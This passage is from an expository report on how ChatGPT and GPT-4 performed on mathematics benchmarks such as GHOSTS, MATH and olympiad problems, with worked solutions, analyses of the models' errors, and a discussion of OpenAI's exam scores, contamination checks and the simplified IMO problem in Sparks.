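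In one integral that Mathematica and Matlab could not solve, the numerator was 16x³ − 42x² + 2x and the denominator was the square root of a polynomial of degree eight. That polynomial equals 1 − (4x⁴ − 14x³ + x²)², and the numerator is the derivative of the expression in brackets. The answer is therefore the inverse sine of 4x⁴ − 14x³ + x², which the network found. ChatGPT missed the same sort of pattern in the exponential example, where it was much easier to see.

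Frieder and colleagues compare ChatGPT with the result on these 500 integrals, but only 20 of the 100 integrals in GHOSTS were made in that way. Another 21 came from the computer algebra program and 59 from integration by parts. A network that Lample and Charton trained on all three kinds got 98.1% of the first kind right on its first answer, 89.1% of the second and 97.2% of the third. Its average for the mixture in GHOSTS would be about 96%, against roughly 4% perfect answers from ChatGPT, so adjusting for the mixture hardly changes the comparison.

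The network did have the advantage of being tested on the kinds of problem it was trained on. When Lample and Charton trained a network only on examples made by differentiation, it solved 99.7% of new integrals of that kind but just 27.5% of those from the computer algebra program, even with 50 attempts at each. It failed on functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x). Differentiating a random function usually gives something longer, so the answers in its training data tended to be shorter than the problems, but the integral of x⁵ sin(x) is much longer than the function itself. The network had apparently learned to give short answers because of how its examples were made, although integrals in general need not be short. It also could do nothing else, whereas ChatGPT would at least attempt any question in mathematics.

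### School competition problems

The 9 January version of ChatGPT gave perfect answers to 29% of the problems from MATH, and GPT-4 gave perfect answers to 70% of the 40 it attempted. The most common error in ChatGPT's answers was wrong calculation, which graders recorded 62 times. According to Frieder and colleagues, the reasoning was often right, but most solutions needed several operations in a row, and ChatGPT usually got at least one wrong. It had trouble with steps such as inverting a fraction or changing a sign when moving a term to the other side of an equation.

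One problem was to find the sum of the composite numbers between 10 and 20. The 9 January version correctly listed 12, 14, 15, 16 and 18, but gave their sum as 84 instead of 75. The grader gave this answer a 4. The 30 January version included the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19 in its list, and also added up that list incorrectly.

GPT-4 could also go wrong on the last step. One problem was to find a school's previous enrolment after a 4% rise to 598. GPT-4 set up the equation correctly but calculated 598 divided by 1.04 as 575.96 instead of 575. The fraction should have been a sign of an error, but GPT-4 rounded the result to 576 because there cannot be a fraction of a student.

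Frieder and colleagues compared ChatGPT's 29% with the roughly 50% that Minerva, Google's specialised model, had scored on MATH. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Minerva was marked only on its final answers, while a grader in GHOSTS could take off a point for a thin explanation. The 30 January version lost a point this way when it correctly gave the greatest common factor of 99 and 100 but didn't show how it got there. The stricter marking probably explains little of the difference, because the 9 January version reached the right answer to eight of the 18 easy problems in the file known as prealgebra, and all eight got a 5.

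The grading also gave models little credit for admitting that they could not answer. One problem describes a figure in drawing commands and asks how many triangles it contains. The correct answer is 8. The two ChatGPT versions answered 2 and 5, and each received a mark of 2. GPT-4 replied that it could not see figures and asked for a description, and it received a mark of 1. Most users would probably prefer that reply to a wrong number.

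### Recall and execution

The 9 January version of ChatGPT could name a Schauder basis from its description but could not integrate x²/2. How well it recalled facts was a poor predictor of how well it carried out procedures.

A single answer can contain the right formulas and a wrong calculation. In one problem, GPT-4 had to find nonzero numbers a and b that are the solutions of x² + ax + b = 0. The public *GHOSTS* files have "comments" in place of "solutions", presumably because of a careless search-and-replace. GPT-4 interpreted "comments" as roots, used the formulas for their sum and product, and correctly wrote a + b = −a and ab = b. Since b is not zero, the second equation gives a = 1, and then the first gives b = −2. GPT-4 instead rearranged the first equation to 2a = −b, substituted −a/2 for b when it should have used −2a, arrived at 2 = 1/2 and concluded that no solution existed.

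Part of the difference is that some tasks leave more room for error than others. A concept can be identified from many wordings of its definition, and a clumsily phrased definition can still be correct. One wrong digit makes a calculation wrong, and Frieder and colleagues found that ChatGPT mostly carried an algebraic mistake through to the end. More steps give more chances for such a mistake, but length can't be the whole explanation, since x²/2 takes only one step.

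The boundary between recognition and calculation also depends on training. After 80 million examples, Lample and Charton's network wrote down antiderivatives without intermediate steps, so even integration had become close to recognition. ChatGPT's low marks therefore do not show that networks of this type cannot calculate. GPT-4's score of 70% on MATH, compared with ChatGPT's 29%, supports the same conclusion, even allowing for the smaller sample.

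Reasoning models have since solved far harder problems than those in MATH, and tests of integration have become stricter. *INTEGRALBENCH* (2025) tests nine later models, including the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on definite integrals, which ask for the area under a curve between two limits. Each model has to give both an exact expression and a decimal value. The decimal makes a lost factor easy to spot, even when the exact expression is hard to compare with the official one. For instance, the area under x²/2 between 0 and 1 is about 0.167, but ChatGPT's antiderivative would give 0.333.

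## Textbook proofs and olympiad problems in GHOSTS

The solver of a proof exercise is given the conclusion and must supply the argument, so remembering a fact or calculating correctly is rarely enough. GHOSTS includes 43 textbook exercises from Rudin's *Functional Analysis*, 66 from *Topology* by James Munkres and 21 from *Probability: Theory and Examples* by Rick Durrett. Frieder and colleagues took the olympiad problems from all the chapters of Engel's book.

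The 9 January version of ChatGPT did best on the first chapter of Munkres, which covers simple set theory and logic. It scored substantially lower on the other textbook chapters and lowest on the olympiad problems.

Some of these proofs only require the solver to write out the definitions and connect them. Others require inventing an example with a certain property and then checking it. An olympiad problem usually depends on an idea that the question doesn't hint at. Frieder and colleagues listed constructing examples, a "lack of ingenious ideas" and definitions that rest on other definitions among ChatGPT's weaknesses. They did not sort their prompts by what each required, so there are no average marks to compare. Most of the evidence comes from the answers they printed as the three best and three worst from the 9 January version.

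The textbook exercises below use three properties of sets:

- A set is **closed** if it contains all its limit points. The interval [0, 1], which includes both its endpoints, is closed. The interval (1, 2] includes 2 but not 1. It is not closed, because its members come as near to 1 as one likes.
- In ordinary space, with any finite number of dimensions, a set is **compact** exactly when it is closed and bounded, meaning that it fits inside some box.
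- A set of vectors is **balanced** if, for every x in the set and every number λ between −1 and 1, the set also contains λx. A disc centred on the origin is balanced. A disc that misses the origin is not, because taking λ = 0 turns any vector into the origin.

As before, A + B means the set of all sums of a member of A and a member of B.

### Unfolding a definition

One exercise is to prove that if A and B are balanced, so is A + B. Take any member of A + B, which must have the form a + b, and any λ between −1 and 1. Then

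λ(a + b) = λa + λb.

Since A is balanced, it contains λa, and since B is balanced, it contains λb. Their sum is therefore in A + B, as the definition requires. ChatGPT gave this proof, which Frieder and colleagues list among the three best textbook answers. The proof requires no invention, because once the definition is written down, there is only one sensible next step.

Another of the three best answers proves an inequality about integrals. Let M be the greatest lower bound of all the numbers that |f| exceeds only on a set of measure zero, a set too small to affect an integral. The exercise is to show that the integral of |fg| is at most M times the integral of |g|. It isn't immediate from the definition that M is itself one of those numbers, so ChatGPT correctly used M + ε, for a small positive ε. Since |f| exceeds M + ε only on a set of measure zero, the integral of |fg| is at most (M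 + ε) times the integral of |g|, and letting ε shrink to zero gives the result. This takes a little more care than the proof about balanced sets, but the argument is standard, and ChatGPT could have learned it from many textbooks.

The remaining "best" answer contains a mistake. A topology on a set X is a collection of subsets of X, called open sets, that obeys three rules. It includes X and the empty set, the union of any number of its members, and the intersection of any finite number of them. The exercise is to show that, given several topologies on X, the sets that belong to all of them also form a topology. One checks each rule in turn. For example, if some sets belong to every topology, so does their union, because each topology obeys the rule about unions.

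ChatGPT checked the rules in this way, but it wrote that each topology contains the intersection of any collection of its members, when the rule covers only finite collections. The broader claim is false on the number line, where the intervals from −1/n to 1/n are all open but have only the point 0 in common, and a single point is not an open set. ChatGPT's sentences about intersections repeat its sentences about unions with one symbol changed. The error is small, since adding the word "finite" would repair the proof, but that word is an essential part of the definition.

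Definitions become harder to unfold when they depend on one another. Frieder and colleagues give the example of an absorbing subset of a topological vector space. Here, a solver has to know what a vector space is, what a topology is, how the two must fit together, and that a set is absorbing if it can be stretched far enough to cover any given vector.

Some textbook proofs also need a step that the definitions do not dictate. One exercise from Rudin is to prove that if A is compact and B is closed, then A + B is closed. ChatGPT began sensibly by taking a point y outside A + B, to show that all points near y are outside it too. In the next sentence it wrote that y = x₁ + x₂ for some x₁ in A and x₂ in B, which contradicts the first step by putting y inside A + B. ChatGPT still went on to the required conclusion, and its answer is one of the three worst.

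A correct proof for ordinary space starts with a sequence of sums a₁ + b₁, a₂ + b₂, … that approaches some point y. We have to show that y is in A + B. The numbers or vectors aₙ may jump about, but because A is compact, some of them, infinitely many, approach a single point a in A. For those same n,

bₙ = (aₙ + bₙ) − aₙ

approaches y − a. Since B is closed, it contains y − a. So y = a + (y − a) is the sum of a member of A and a member of B. Every line is easy to check, but the solver has to think of using compactness to pin down the aₙ first, after which the bₙ have no freedom left.

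### Building an example

The other two of the three worst textbook answers were replies to requests for examples. One prompt asked for a proof that the sum of two closed sets may not be closed, which takes only one example. ChatGPT offered A = [0, 1] and B = (1, 2], and stated that both are closed and that A + B = [0, 2] is not.

All of this is wrong except that A is closed. B is not closed, because it lacks its limit point 1. The sum is (1, 3], not [0, 2], and [0, 2] is closed. No closed B would have worked with ChatGPT's A, since [0, 1] is compact and the sum of a compact set and a closed set is always closed. That result is part of the same exercise in Rudin's book, but ChatGPT received each prompt in a new chat, without the other parts.

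It follows that on the number line both sets in a true example must be unbounded. One such pair is

A = {1, 2, 3, …} and B = {−n + 1/n : n = 2, 3, 4, …}.

The members of B are −1½, −2⅔, −3¾ and so on. Neighbouring members of each set are at least 1 apart, so neither set has any limit points, and both are closed. Adding n from A to −n + 1/n from B gives 1/n, so A + B contains 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …, which approach 0. But 0 is not in A + B, because some whole number m would have to equal n − 1/n, which is never whole when n is 2 or more. So A + B is not closed.

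One finds this example by working backwards from the goal. The sums must approach a point that is not itself a sum, while the members of A and B go to infinity in opposite directions so that neither set has a limit point. The fractions 1/n make the sums approach 0 without reaching it.

The other request was for a function on the number line that is continuous at exactly one point. ChatGPT suggested the function that equals x² everywhere except at 0, where it equals 1, and claimed that it is continuous only at 0. In fact, it is continuous everywhere except at 0. Its values approach 0 as x approaches 0, but its value at 0 is 1.

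One function that is continuous only at 0 equals x when x is rational (a fraction of whole numbers) and 0 when x is irrational. It is continuous at 0 because its value is never further from 0 than x is. Near any other point c, there are rational numbers where the function is close to c and irrational numbers where it is 0, so it does not approach a single value. The standard method is to start with a function that is discontinuous everywhere and make it continuous at one point. ChatGPT instead started with a continuous function and made it discontinuous at one point.

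The 30 January version produced a false example without being asked for one. The prompt told it to prove that if A and B are compact, so is A + B, the exercise whose short proof appeared at the beginning of this report. ChatGPT replied that the statement "is wrong in general" and gave a counterexample in the plane, with A the horizontal segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) and B the vertical segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1). It correctly worked out that their sum is the square with corners at (±1, ±1), but then claimed that this square is not compact. The square is compact because it is bounded and includes its edges, which makes it closed. The grader gave the answer a 2, with error codes for false statements, a missing step and an unsupported conclusion.

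In all three cases ChatGPT gave an example that a textbook might well show on a nearby page. Half-open intervals illustrate sets that are not closed, a parabola with one displaced point illustrates a discontinuity, and two crossed segments are a natural picture of a sum of sets. ChatGPT then asserted without proof that the example had the required property. The mathematician Timothy Gowers later noticed a similar weakness in GPT-4. The way these models generate text probably made it worse. ChatGPT wrote down each example before checking it and could not delete what it had written, so it could recover only by retracting the example partway through the answer.

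Anyone who knows the definitions can refute each of these examples in a line or two, so lack of space or time does not explain the errors. The same version of ChatGPT could usually state the relevant definitions when asked, but it did not apply them to the objects it had just proposed.

### Finding the decisive idea

On the olympiad problems, 75% of the 9 January version's answers got a 2. Graders gave a 3 when an answer began to show promise. Only one answer got a 4, and none got a 5.

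One of the problems starts with an ordinary 8 × 8 chessboard. Each move changes the color of every square in a row, a column or a 2 × 2 block, turning white to black and black to white. The question is whether a series of moves can leave just one black square.

The answer is no. Suppose a row has k black squares, and therefore 8 − k white ones. After the move it has 8 − k black squares, so the number of black squares on the board has changed by

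(8 − k) − k = 8 − 2k,

which is even. In the same way, repainting a 2 × 2 block changes the number by 4 − 2k. The board starts with 32 black squares, so the number is even at the start and stays even after every move. It can never be 1.

Bogomolny's *Changing Colors, an Interactive Activity* solves the version with rows and columns by using an invariant, a quantity that stays the same under every allowed move. Here, the invariant is whether the number of black squares is even or odd. With an invariant, a solver doesn't have to check the enormous number of possible sequences of moves. But the question mentions neither evenness nor counting, and a solver who starts by trying out moves may never think of them.

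ChatGPT answered that the goal was reachable and gave two methods: repainting the 2 × 2 block in the top left corner, or repainting the first column. It claimed that either would leave a single black square in the bottom right corner of the board. But a 2 × 2 block contains two black squares and two white ones, and a column contains four of each, so repainting either leaves 32 black squares, as many as before.

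The prompt copies Engel's wording, which does not define "repaint". If a player could paint a whole row or column any colour, they could reach the goal by painting every row white, then the top row black, and then every column except the first white, which leaves one black square in the corner. ChatGPT's "yes" would then be correct, but its methods would still fail, because a single move affects at most eight squares and at least 31 black squares have to be removed. Futility Closet's *paint job* (2021), which takes the row-and-column version from a Russian problem book, avoids the ambiguity by stating that each square changes to the opposite colour.

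Solutions to this puzzle were therefore on the public web well before 2023. OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT on them, but if so, they did not help. Frieder and colleagues knew that Engel's own solutions might also be in the training data. They thought this mattered less than usual because the solutions are so brief that repeating one would not show that a model understood the problem.

Breaking a problem's conditions was a common fault in the olympiad answers. Graders recorded eight cases, more than in any other part of GHOSTS. In one attempt at a chessboard problem, ChatGPT changed only five squares.

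Another problem starts with n ones on a blackboard. Each step erases any two numbers a and b and replaces them with (a + b)/4. After n − 1 steps a single number remains, and the problem is to prove that it is at least 1/n. With four ones, combining them in pairs gives 1/2 and 1/2, and then 1/4. Adding the ones in one at a time gives 1/2, then 3/8, then 11/32, which is larger than 1/4. The proof is difficult because the result depends on the order of the steps, and the proof must cover every order.

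The decisive idea is to look at the reciprocals of the numbers. Since (a − b)² is never negative, (a + b)² is at least 4ab. Dividing both sides by ab(a + b) gives

1/a + 1/b ≥ 4/(a + b).

The right side is the reciprocal of the new number, and the left side is the sum of the reciprocals of the two numbers it replaces. So the sum of the reciprocals of all the numbers on the board never rises. It starts at n, because there are n ones. If the last number is x, then 1/x is at most n, so x is at least 1/n. The sum is not strictly an invariant, since it can fall, but a quantity that can change in only one direction is enough for this proof.

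ChatGPT tried induction, which means proving a statement for the smallest case and then showing that if it holds for a number k, it also holds for k + 1. ChatGPT handled the smallest case correctly: two ones become (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. It then assumed that the statement holds for k ones and considered k + 1 ones. It wrote that one can replace any two of them with their average, which is at least 1/(k + 1) "by the induction hypothesis", and declared the proof complete.

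The rule calls for a quarter of the sum, not the average. More seriously, the induction hypothesis doesn't apply. After one step, the board has k − 1 ones and one 1/2, but ChatGPT's hypothesis covers only boards of k ones. Its answer is laid out as an induction proof but doesn't prove the inductive step. Frieder and colleagues nevertheless list it among the three best olympiad answers.

Induction can prove the result if one first strengthens the claim: for any positive numbers on the board, the last number is at least 1 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. This version covers a board with a half on it, so the step from k to k + 1 works, by the inequality above. ChatGPT knew how to use induction but didn't find the stronger claim, which requires the idea about reciprocals.

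The 9 January version used induction on many of the olympiad problems. Frieder and colleagues write that this was not necessarily wrong but was very far from the solutions in the book, and that the mistakes were easy to see. In one of these problems, a player starts with the integers from 1 to 4n − 1 and repeatedly replaces any two with their difference. The task is to prove that the last remaining integer is even. The starting integers add up to 2n(4n − 1), which is even, and replacing a and b with a − b lowers the total by 2b, so the total stays even until one integer is left.

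The case n = 1 involves the integers 1, 2 and 3, but ChatGPT started with 1, 2, 3 and 4. It then followed one sequence of moves to an even number, making a mistake on the way. Even without the mistake, this would have shown only that a player can finish with an even number, not that every sequence of moves ends with one.

ChatGPT sometimes found the right idea. For another of the three best olympiad answers, the task was to prove that if the numbers 1 to n are arranged in any order and each step swaps two neighbours, an odd number of steps can never restore the original arrangement. ChatGPT suggested counting inversions, which are pairs of numbers in the wrong order. Swapping two neighbours reverses the order of only that pair, so the count changes by exactly 1. An odd number of swaps therefore changes the count from even to odd or from odd to even, so the arrangement cannot be the original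 one.

But ChatGPT wrote that a swap does *not* change whether the count is even or odd, and in the next sentence that an odd number of swaps makes an even count odd. The conclusion is right but contradicts the reason given for it. ChatGPT also assumed that the numbers start in increasing order, although the problem allows any order. It probably recognised the topic, since inversions appear in every algebra textbook that discusses permutations. The blackboard problem, by contrast, contains no standard term that would suggest using reciprocals.

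Marking such answers takes judgement because a proof can be correct without resembling the one in the book. Frieder and colleagues mention a website with 122 proofs of Pythagoras' theorem. They later chose 14 difficult prompts as a quick test for new models and wrote full solutions and explanations so that people without mathematical training could mark the answers. Such people could easily mark an answer that follows the written solution or is plainly absurd, but an expert would still have to read a valid proof that differs from it.

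### Asking for a step-by-step answer

Language models had already scored higher on school word problems when they wrote out their working, and OpenAI recommended asking for it. Frieder and colleagues tried this on olympiad problems by rewording 24 of the prompts. They either began the prompt with "Let's answer this question step by step" or made the task more explicit with words such as "Prove that" or "Show that".

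The new wording raised the 9 January version's average mark only slightly. The model's answers contained fewer wrong or vague statements and fewer wrong calculations, but more faulty logic. This may be because a longer argument contains more inferences that could be wrong, while a vague answer may contain hardly any.

The sample is too small to say much more than that. Each version answered each wording only once, and ChatGPT's answers varied by chance. The researchers also reported the two kinds of rewording together, although they do different things. Asking for steps encourages a model to write more working. Adding "Prove that" makes clear that the statement is true and needs a proof. Some of Engel's problems, such as the one about covering a rectangle with strips, are bare statements that leave the solver to infer this.

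ChatGPT did not always respond to the request for steps. One reworded prompt asked it to derive tests for divisibility by 9 and 11. A short derivation uses the fact that every power of 10 is one more than a multiple of 9 (10 = 9 + 1, 100 = 99 + 1), so a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder on division by 9. Powers of 10 are alternately one more and one less than a multiple of 11 (1, 10 = 11 − 1, 100 = 99 + 1), so the test for 11 alternately adds and subtracts the digits.

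ChatGPT stated these tests but didn't derive them. It also added a false test for 9, using the difference between the digits in odd and even positions. For 11 this difference is 0, which is divisible by 9, but 11 is not. This is the third of the "best" olympiad answers, and all three have serious faults.

Asking for steps on the chessboard problem changed ChatGPT's method but not its conclusion. It now proposed painting the first row and first column black and then the top left square white. Even if the rules allowed this, it would leave 38 black squares on a normal chessboard. Written steps help with a calculation because each one makes the next easier, but they can't help in the same way when the solver hasn't yet found a quantity worth calculating.

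GPT-4 also failed the olympiad file, even though some of the ten prompts may have been reworded. Frieder and colleagues avoided more elaborate methods, such as putting worked examples in the prompt or having a model explore several approaches. They wanted to measure how the models normally performed, and the extra answers would have taken even more time to mark. Their results therefore do not show how much better ChatGPT or GPT-4 might have done with these methods.

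Later models could find such ideas themselves, including in research. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites a July 2026 paper by Weibo Fu, Yanjun Han and colleagues on sums of independent random variables, a central topic of Durrett's textbook. The July paper's abstract attributes the proof to ChatGPT 5.6 Pro.

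## GPT-4's exam scores and the olympiad problem it was said to solve

GPT-4 failed the olympiad file in GHOSTS, but the first reports on the model, in March 2023, were much more favourable. OpenAI published exam scores that put GPT-4 ahead of most students on some tests. The same month, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which included GPT-4's proof of a problem adapted from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

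### The exam scores

The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The SAT is an admissions test for American universities, and AP Calculus BC covers roughly a first university course in calculus. The AMC 10 and the harder AMC 12 are 25-question multiple-choice competitions for school pupils. A percentile is the share of human test-takers with a lower score.

| Test | GPT-4 | Percentile | GPT-3.5 | Percentile |
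|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 700 out of 800 | about 89th | 590 | about 70th |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 out of 5 | 43rd–59th | 1 | 0–7th |
| AMC 10 | 30 out of 150 | 6th–12th | 36 | 10th–19th |
| AMC 12 | 60 out of 150 | 45th–66th | 30 | 4th–8th |
| GSM8K | 92.0% | – | 57.1% | – |

The most striking improvement is in calculus, where the grade rose from the lowest possible to the second highest. But each grade covers a wide range of scores. GPT-4 earned a 4 with 25 of the 45 multiple-choice questions right and half of the marks on the written ones.

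The GSM8K scores exaggerate the difference between the two models. GPT-4's prompt included five worked examples with the reasoning written out, but the results table does not list such examples for GPT-3.5. OpenAI had also included some of the practice problems published with GSM8K and MATH in GPT-4's training data. It therefore recommended treating the 92% as between a score on an unfamiliar kind of problem and a score on a test the model had trained for.

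### Worse than a blank sheet

GPT-4 got five questions right on the AMC 10 and ten on the AMC 12. According to AoPS Wiki, a reference site for competition mathematics, a correct answer on the AMC 10 earns 6 points, a blank earns 1.5 and a wrong answer earns none. A student who left all 25 questions blank would score 37.5, more than GPT-4's 30. Each question has five options, so random guessing would also score 30 on average.

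OpenAI's method made GPT-4 choose a letter for every question, so it couldn't earn the points given for blanks. If it had been able to identify the five questions it got right and had left the other 20 blank, it would have scored 5 × 6 + 20 × 1.5 = 60.

GPT-4's better result on the harder paper, the AMC 12, is odd but may be chance. If it were equally good at both, a gap of five or more right answers would still turn up about one time in five. OpenAI also tested the base model, GPT-4 before the additional training that made it a chatbot. That model did better on the easier paper, with seven right answers on the AMC 10 and five on the AMC 12.

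The percentiles make the gap look larger than it is, because many pupils have similar scores. Without image input, GPT-4 got eight questions right on the AMC 12, which put it between the 19th and 40th percentiles. Two more right answers moved it to between the 45th and 66th. These ranges are estimates, because the exams were from 2022 but OpenAI used the score distributions from November 2021. The organisers had not yet published the new ones.

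### OpenAI's test for contamination

OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the exam questions. It removed spaces and symbols from both the questions and the training text, then picked three random 50-character strings from each question. If any of the three appeared in the training text, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then recalculated the exam score without the contaminated questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

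This made little difference in mathematics. The search flagged four of the 58 multiple-choice questions on SAT Math, and GPT-4 had answered all four correctly. Without them its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 87.0%. The search flagged one question on each AMC paper, and GPT-4 got both wrong.

The test can detect only near-exact copies. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* points out that the strings would not match if the training data contained the same problem with different names and numbers. A pupil who has memorised the solution to a problem about a train going 60 miles an hour has a large advantage on the same problem about a bus going 75. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences could hide a match and that the test could also produce false alarms. In mathematics, for example, x + 3 and x − 3 would both become x3 once the symbols were removed.

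Programming contests provided clearer evidence of memorisation, because every problem has a date. Most of GPT-4's training data dated from September 2021 or earlier. Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the contest website Codeforces, but none of ten recent easy ones. AI Snake Oil then tested it on easy problems from different parts of 2021, and it regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September.

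No one could run the same experiment on the SAT because its questions are hard to sort by date. The two AMC exams were newer than most of the training data, and GPT-4 did badly on one and moderately on the other. That fits the idea that familiar questions had raised its other scores, but the AMC questions are also harder than the SAT's, so the comparison can't show whether familiarity explains the difference.

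### Arithmetic and planning

In a talk at MIT, Bubeck argued that GPT-4 is intelligent if intelligence means solving problems, thinking abstractly and reasoning about new things. He also described a simple failure, which the writer Cal Newport recounts. Bubeck's team gave GPT-4 the equation

7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92

and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. "The arithmetic is shaky," Bubeck explained.

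The total must rise by 14, which is two sevens, so the 4 must become a 6. This is the only change that works with whole numbers. A model that begins its reply with the new equation must choose the 6 before it has written the 14, just as with the carry in 29 + 57.

GPT-4 had the same trouble with a poem whose last line had to be the first line in reverse. It began with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which works as a first line but makes no sense in reverse. A poet would avoid this by thinking about the last line while choosing the first.

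Second Thoughts' *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them* describes a similar test, in which GPT-4 had to come up with a three-digit prime number. GPT-4 chose the digits 2, 3 and 7, joined them into 237 and declared the result prime, but 237 is 3 × 79. It had already failed when it chose the digits, because they add up to 12, so every arrangement of them is divisible by 3.

Newport concluded that language models could never plan, however large, because information passes through the network in only one direction. One of his readers objected that this is true only of a single token, and that a model can write out a plan and then follow it. Reasoning models have since solved olympiad problems that require a lot of planning, so the reader was closer to the truth.

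### The problem from the 2022 olympiad

The original problem concerns functions f that turn positive numbers into positive numbers. It asks for every such f with the following property: for each x, there is exactly one y with

x·f(y) + y·f(x) ≤ 2.

AoPS Wiki's *2022 IMO Problems/Problem 2* gives f(x) = 1/x as the only solution. For this function the left side is x/y + y/x, which equals 2 when y = x and is larger for every other y. The hard part is proving that there are no other solutions.

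Bubeck and colleagues gave GPT-4 a simplified version about a function g, in which the condition is

g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy.

Dividing the first condition by xy, replacing x and y by 1/x and 1/y, and writing g(x) for x·f(1/x) gives the second. The solution f(x) = 1/x then becomes g(x) = x². The new form is easier to work with because its right side, 2xy, suggests the well-known inequality x² + y² ≥ 2xy.

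It helps to call y a partner of x when the two satisfy the condition. Every number has exactly one partner, and if y is the partner of x, then x is the partner of y, because swapping them leaves the condition unchanged. GPT-4 considered the case in which some x has g(x) > x². Its argument, with the gaps filled in, goes like this:

1. Let y be the partner of x. Then g(y) must be less than y². Otherwise g(x) + g(y) would be greater than x² + y², which is at least 2xy, and y would not be a partner of x.
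2. Since g(y) < y², we have g(y) + g(y) < 2y², so y is its own partner.
3. But x is also a partner of y, and x is not y, because g(x) is above x² and g(y) is below y². So y has two partners, which the problem rules out.

This shows that g(x) ≤ x² for every x, which makes every number its own partner. One way to show that g(x) cannot be less than x² is to consider any y other than x. This y is not a partner of x, so g(x) + g(y) > 2xy. Since g(y) ≤ y², it follows that g(x) > 2xy − y². As y approaches x, the right side approaches x², so g(x) is at least x².

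Bubeck and colleagues called GPT-4's proof correct. The idea is right, but GPT-4 did not write it out properly. In step 1 it claimed the sum would be too large without giving the reason, which is x² + y². It also used one letter for different numbers, so the final contradiction is hard to follow. A generous grader would call the proof correct but in need of editing, while a strict one would say it leaves out the main step.

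In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) called the claim that GPT-4 had solved an IMO-level problem extremely misleading because Bubeck and colleagues had simplified the problem so much. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the original wording, it produced the right function with a bad argument.

GPT-4's argument began with the claim that x·f(y) + y·f(x) must equal 2 for the partner y. Its reasoning was that if the sum were less than 2, a slightly larger y would be a second partner. As Ma and colleagues note, this assumes that f is continuous, which isn't given in the problem. If f can jump, even a tiny increase in y might push the sum above 2.

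GPT-4 then swapped x and y in the equation x·f(y) + y·f(x) = 2. This gives y·f(x) + x·f(y) = 2, the same equation with its terms in the other order. From these two equations GPT-4 concluded that x·f(y) = y·f(x), as if a + b = 2 and b + a = 2 proved that a = b. It then concluded that x = y, which wouldn't follow even if the previous line were right. Putting y = x into the equation gives 2x·f(x) = 2, so f(x) = 1/x.

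GPT-4's final check was also faulty. The model wrote the left side as x·(1/x) + y·(1/x) instead of x·(1/y) + y·(1/x), and it considered only the case x = y, without showing that other values of y fail.

Ma and colleagues judged the proof completely wrong. They were right that it fails, but not about every detail. They say GPT-4's boldest claim is that the partner of x's partner is x, but this is true and follows immediately from the symmetry of the condition. GPT-4's mistake was to treat the swapped equation as new information.

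These flaws in GPT-4's answer to the original problem do not show that its proof of the simplified one was wrong, but they suggest that the rewording mattered. GPT-4 may have needed a person to put the problem in a form that pointed to the right inequality, which olympiad contestants must find for themselves. However, Ma and colleagues printed only one answer, and GPT-4's answers varied by chance.

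There are also good reasons to take the Microsoft example seriously. The contest took place in July 2022, after the cutoff for most of GPT-4's training data, and the reworded problem was even less likely to be in that data. The proof also requires looking at the partner of y after choosing y as the partner of x, an idea the question doesn't mention. None of the olympiad answers that Frieder and colleagues printed from the January version of ChatGPT came as close to a complete proof. One success shows that GPT-4 could sometimes find such an argument, but not how often.

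### Why the verdicts differed

GPT-4's answer to the original IMO problem would get full marks on a final-answer test but very few from someone grading the proof. Most of the mathematics scores OpenAI reported came from tests of the first kind, whereas GHOSTS graders read the whole argument. *Sparks* does discuss GPT-4's working. According to *ARB* (2023), which introduced a collection of advanced problems, *Sparks* sorted the errors on GSM8K and MATH into arithmetic mistakes, misunderstood questions and wrong approaches. None of these categories quite fits a false inference, such as concluding that a = b from a + b = b + a.

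*ARB* added a category for logical errors and found that these were the most common errors on proof-like problems. Graders recorded logical errors in 72% of GPT-4's answers to these problems and arithmetic mistakes in 16%, and judged 5% of the answers correct. The paper cautions that graders may have missed some arithmetic mistakes in answers that were clearly on the wrong track.

Faulty arguments also earned marks on entrance-exam questions. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) examined GPT-4's working on 100 problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. GPT-4 scored 27.25 out of 100, but only 20 of its solutions were free of errors. The most common errors were failing to recall a necessary concept (34 solutions) and miscalculating (30).

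GPT-4's scores on the MATH collection also varied widely with the difficulty of the problems and the way researchers posed them. It gave perfect answers to 70% of the MATH problems in miniGHOSTS, which cover all levels of difficulty. Ma and colleagues cite a study that used only the hardest level, where GPT-4 got 29% right when asked directly. Its accuracy there was 55% in prealgebra but 3% in intermediate algebra. When GPT-4 worked through each problem in a conversation, the overall figure rose to 45%.

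Frieder and colleagues suspected that the many positive reports about exams were "a potential case of selection bias". This is a fairer criticism of *Sparks* than of OpenAI's report. Bubeck and colleagues picked examples to show what GPT-4 could do, and a reader can't tell how many similar problems it failed. OpenAI published its good results alongside bad ones, including an AMC 10 score lower than a blank answer sheet would get, although news coverage favoured the bar exam.

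OpenAI compared GPT-4 with everyone who took a school exam, while Frieder and colleagues had graduate students in mathematics in mind. GPT-4 could easily be better than most school exam takers and worse than most of those graduate students, so the two sets of results are compatible. The disagreement is mainly about the olympiad problem. Giving GPT-4 each wording twenty times and having the same people grade all forty proofs would have shown how much the simplification helped.

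## Mathematicians working on undergraduate proofs with GPT-4

GHOSTS graders marked only the first reply to each prompt, but people who use a chatbot for mathematics can also ask follow-up questions, point out mistakes and request hints. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied such conversations. Volunteers tried to prove undergraduate theorems with a model's help and rated every reply. Three experts on the research team then questioned GPT-4 in more depth.

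### The sessions

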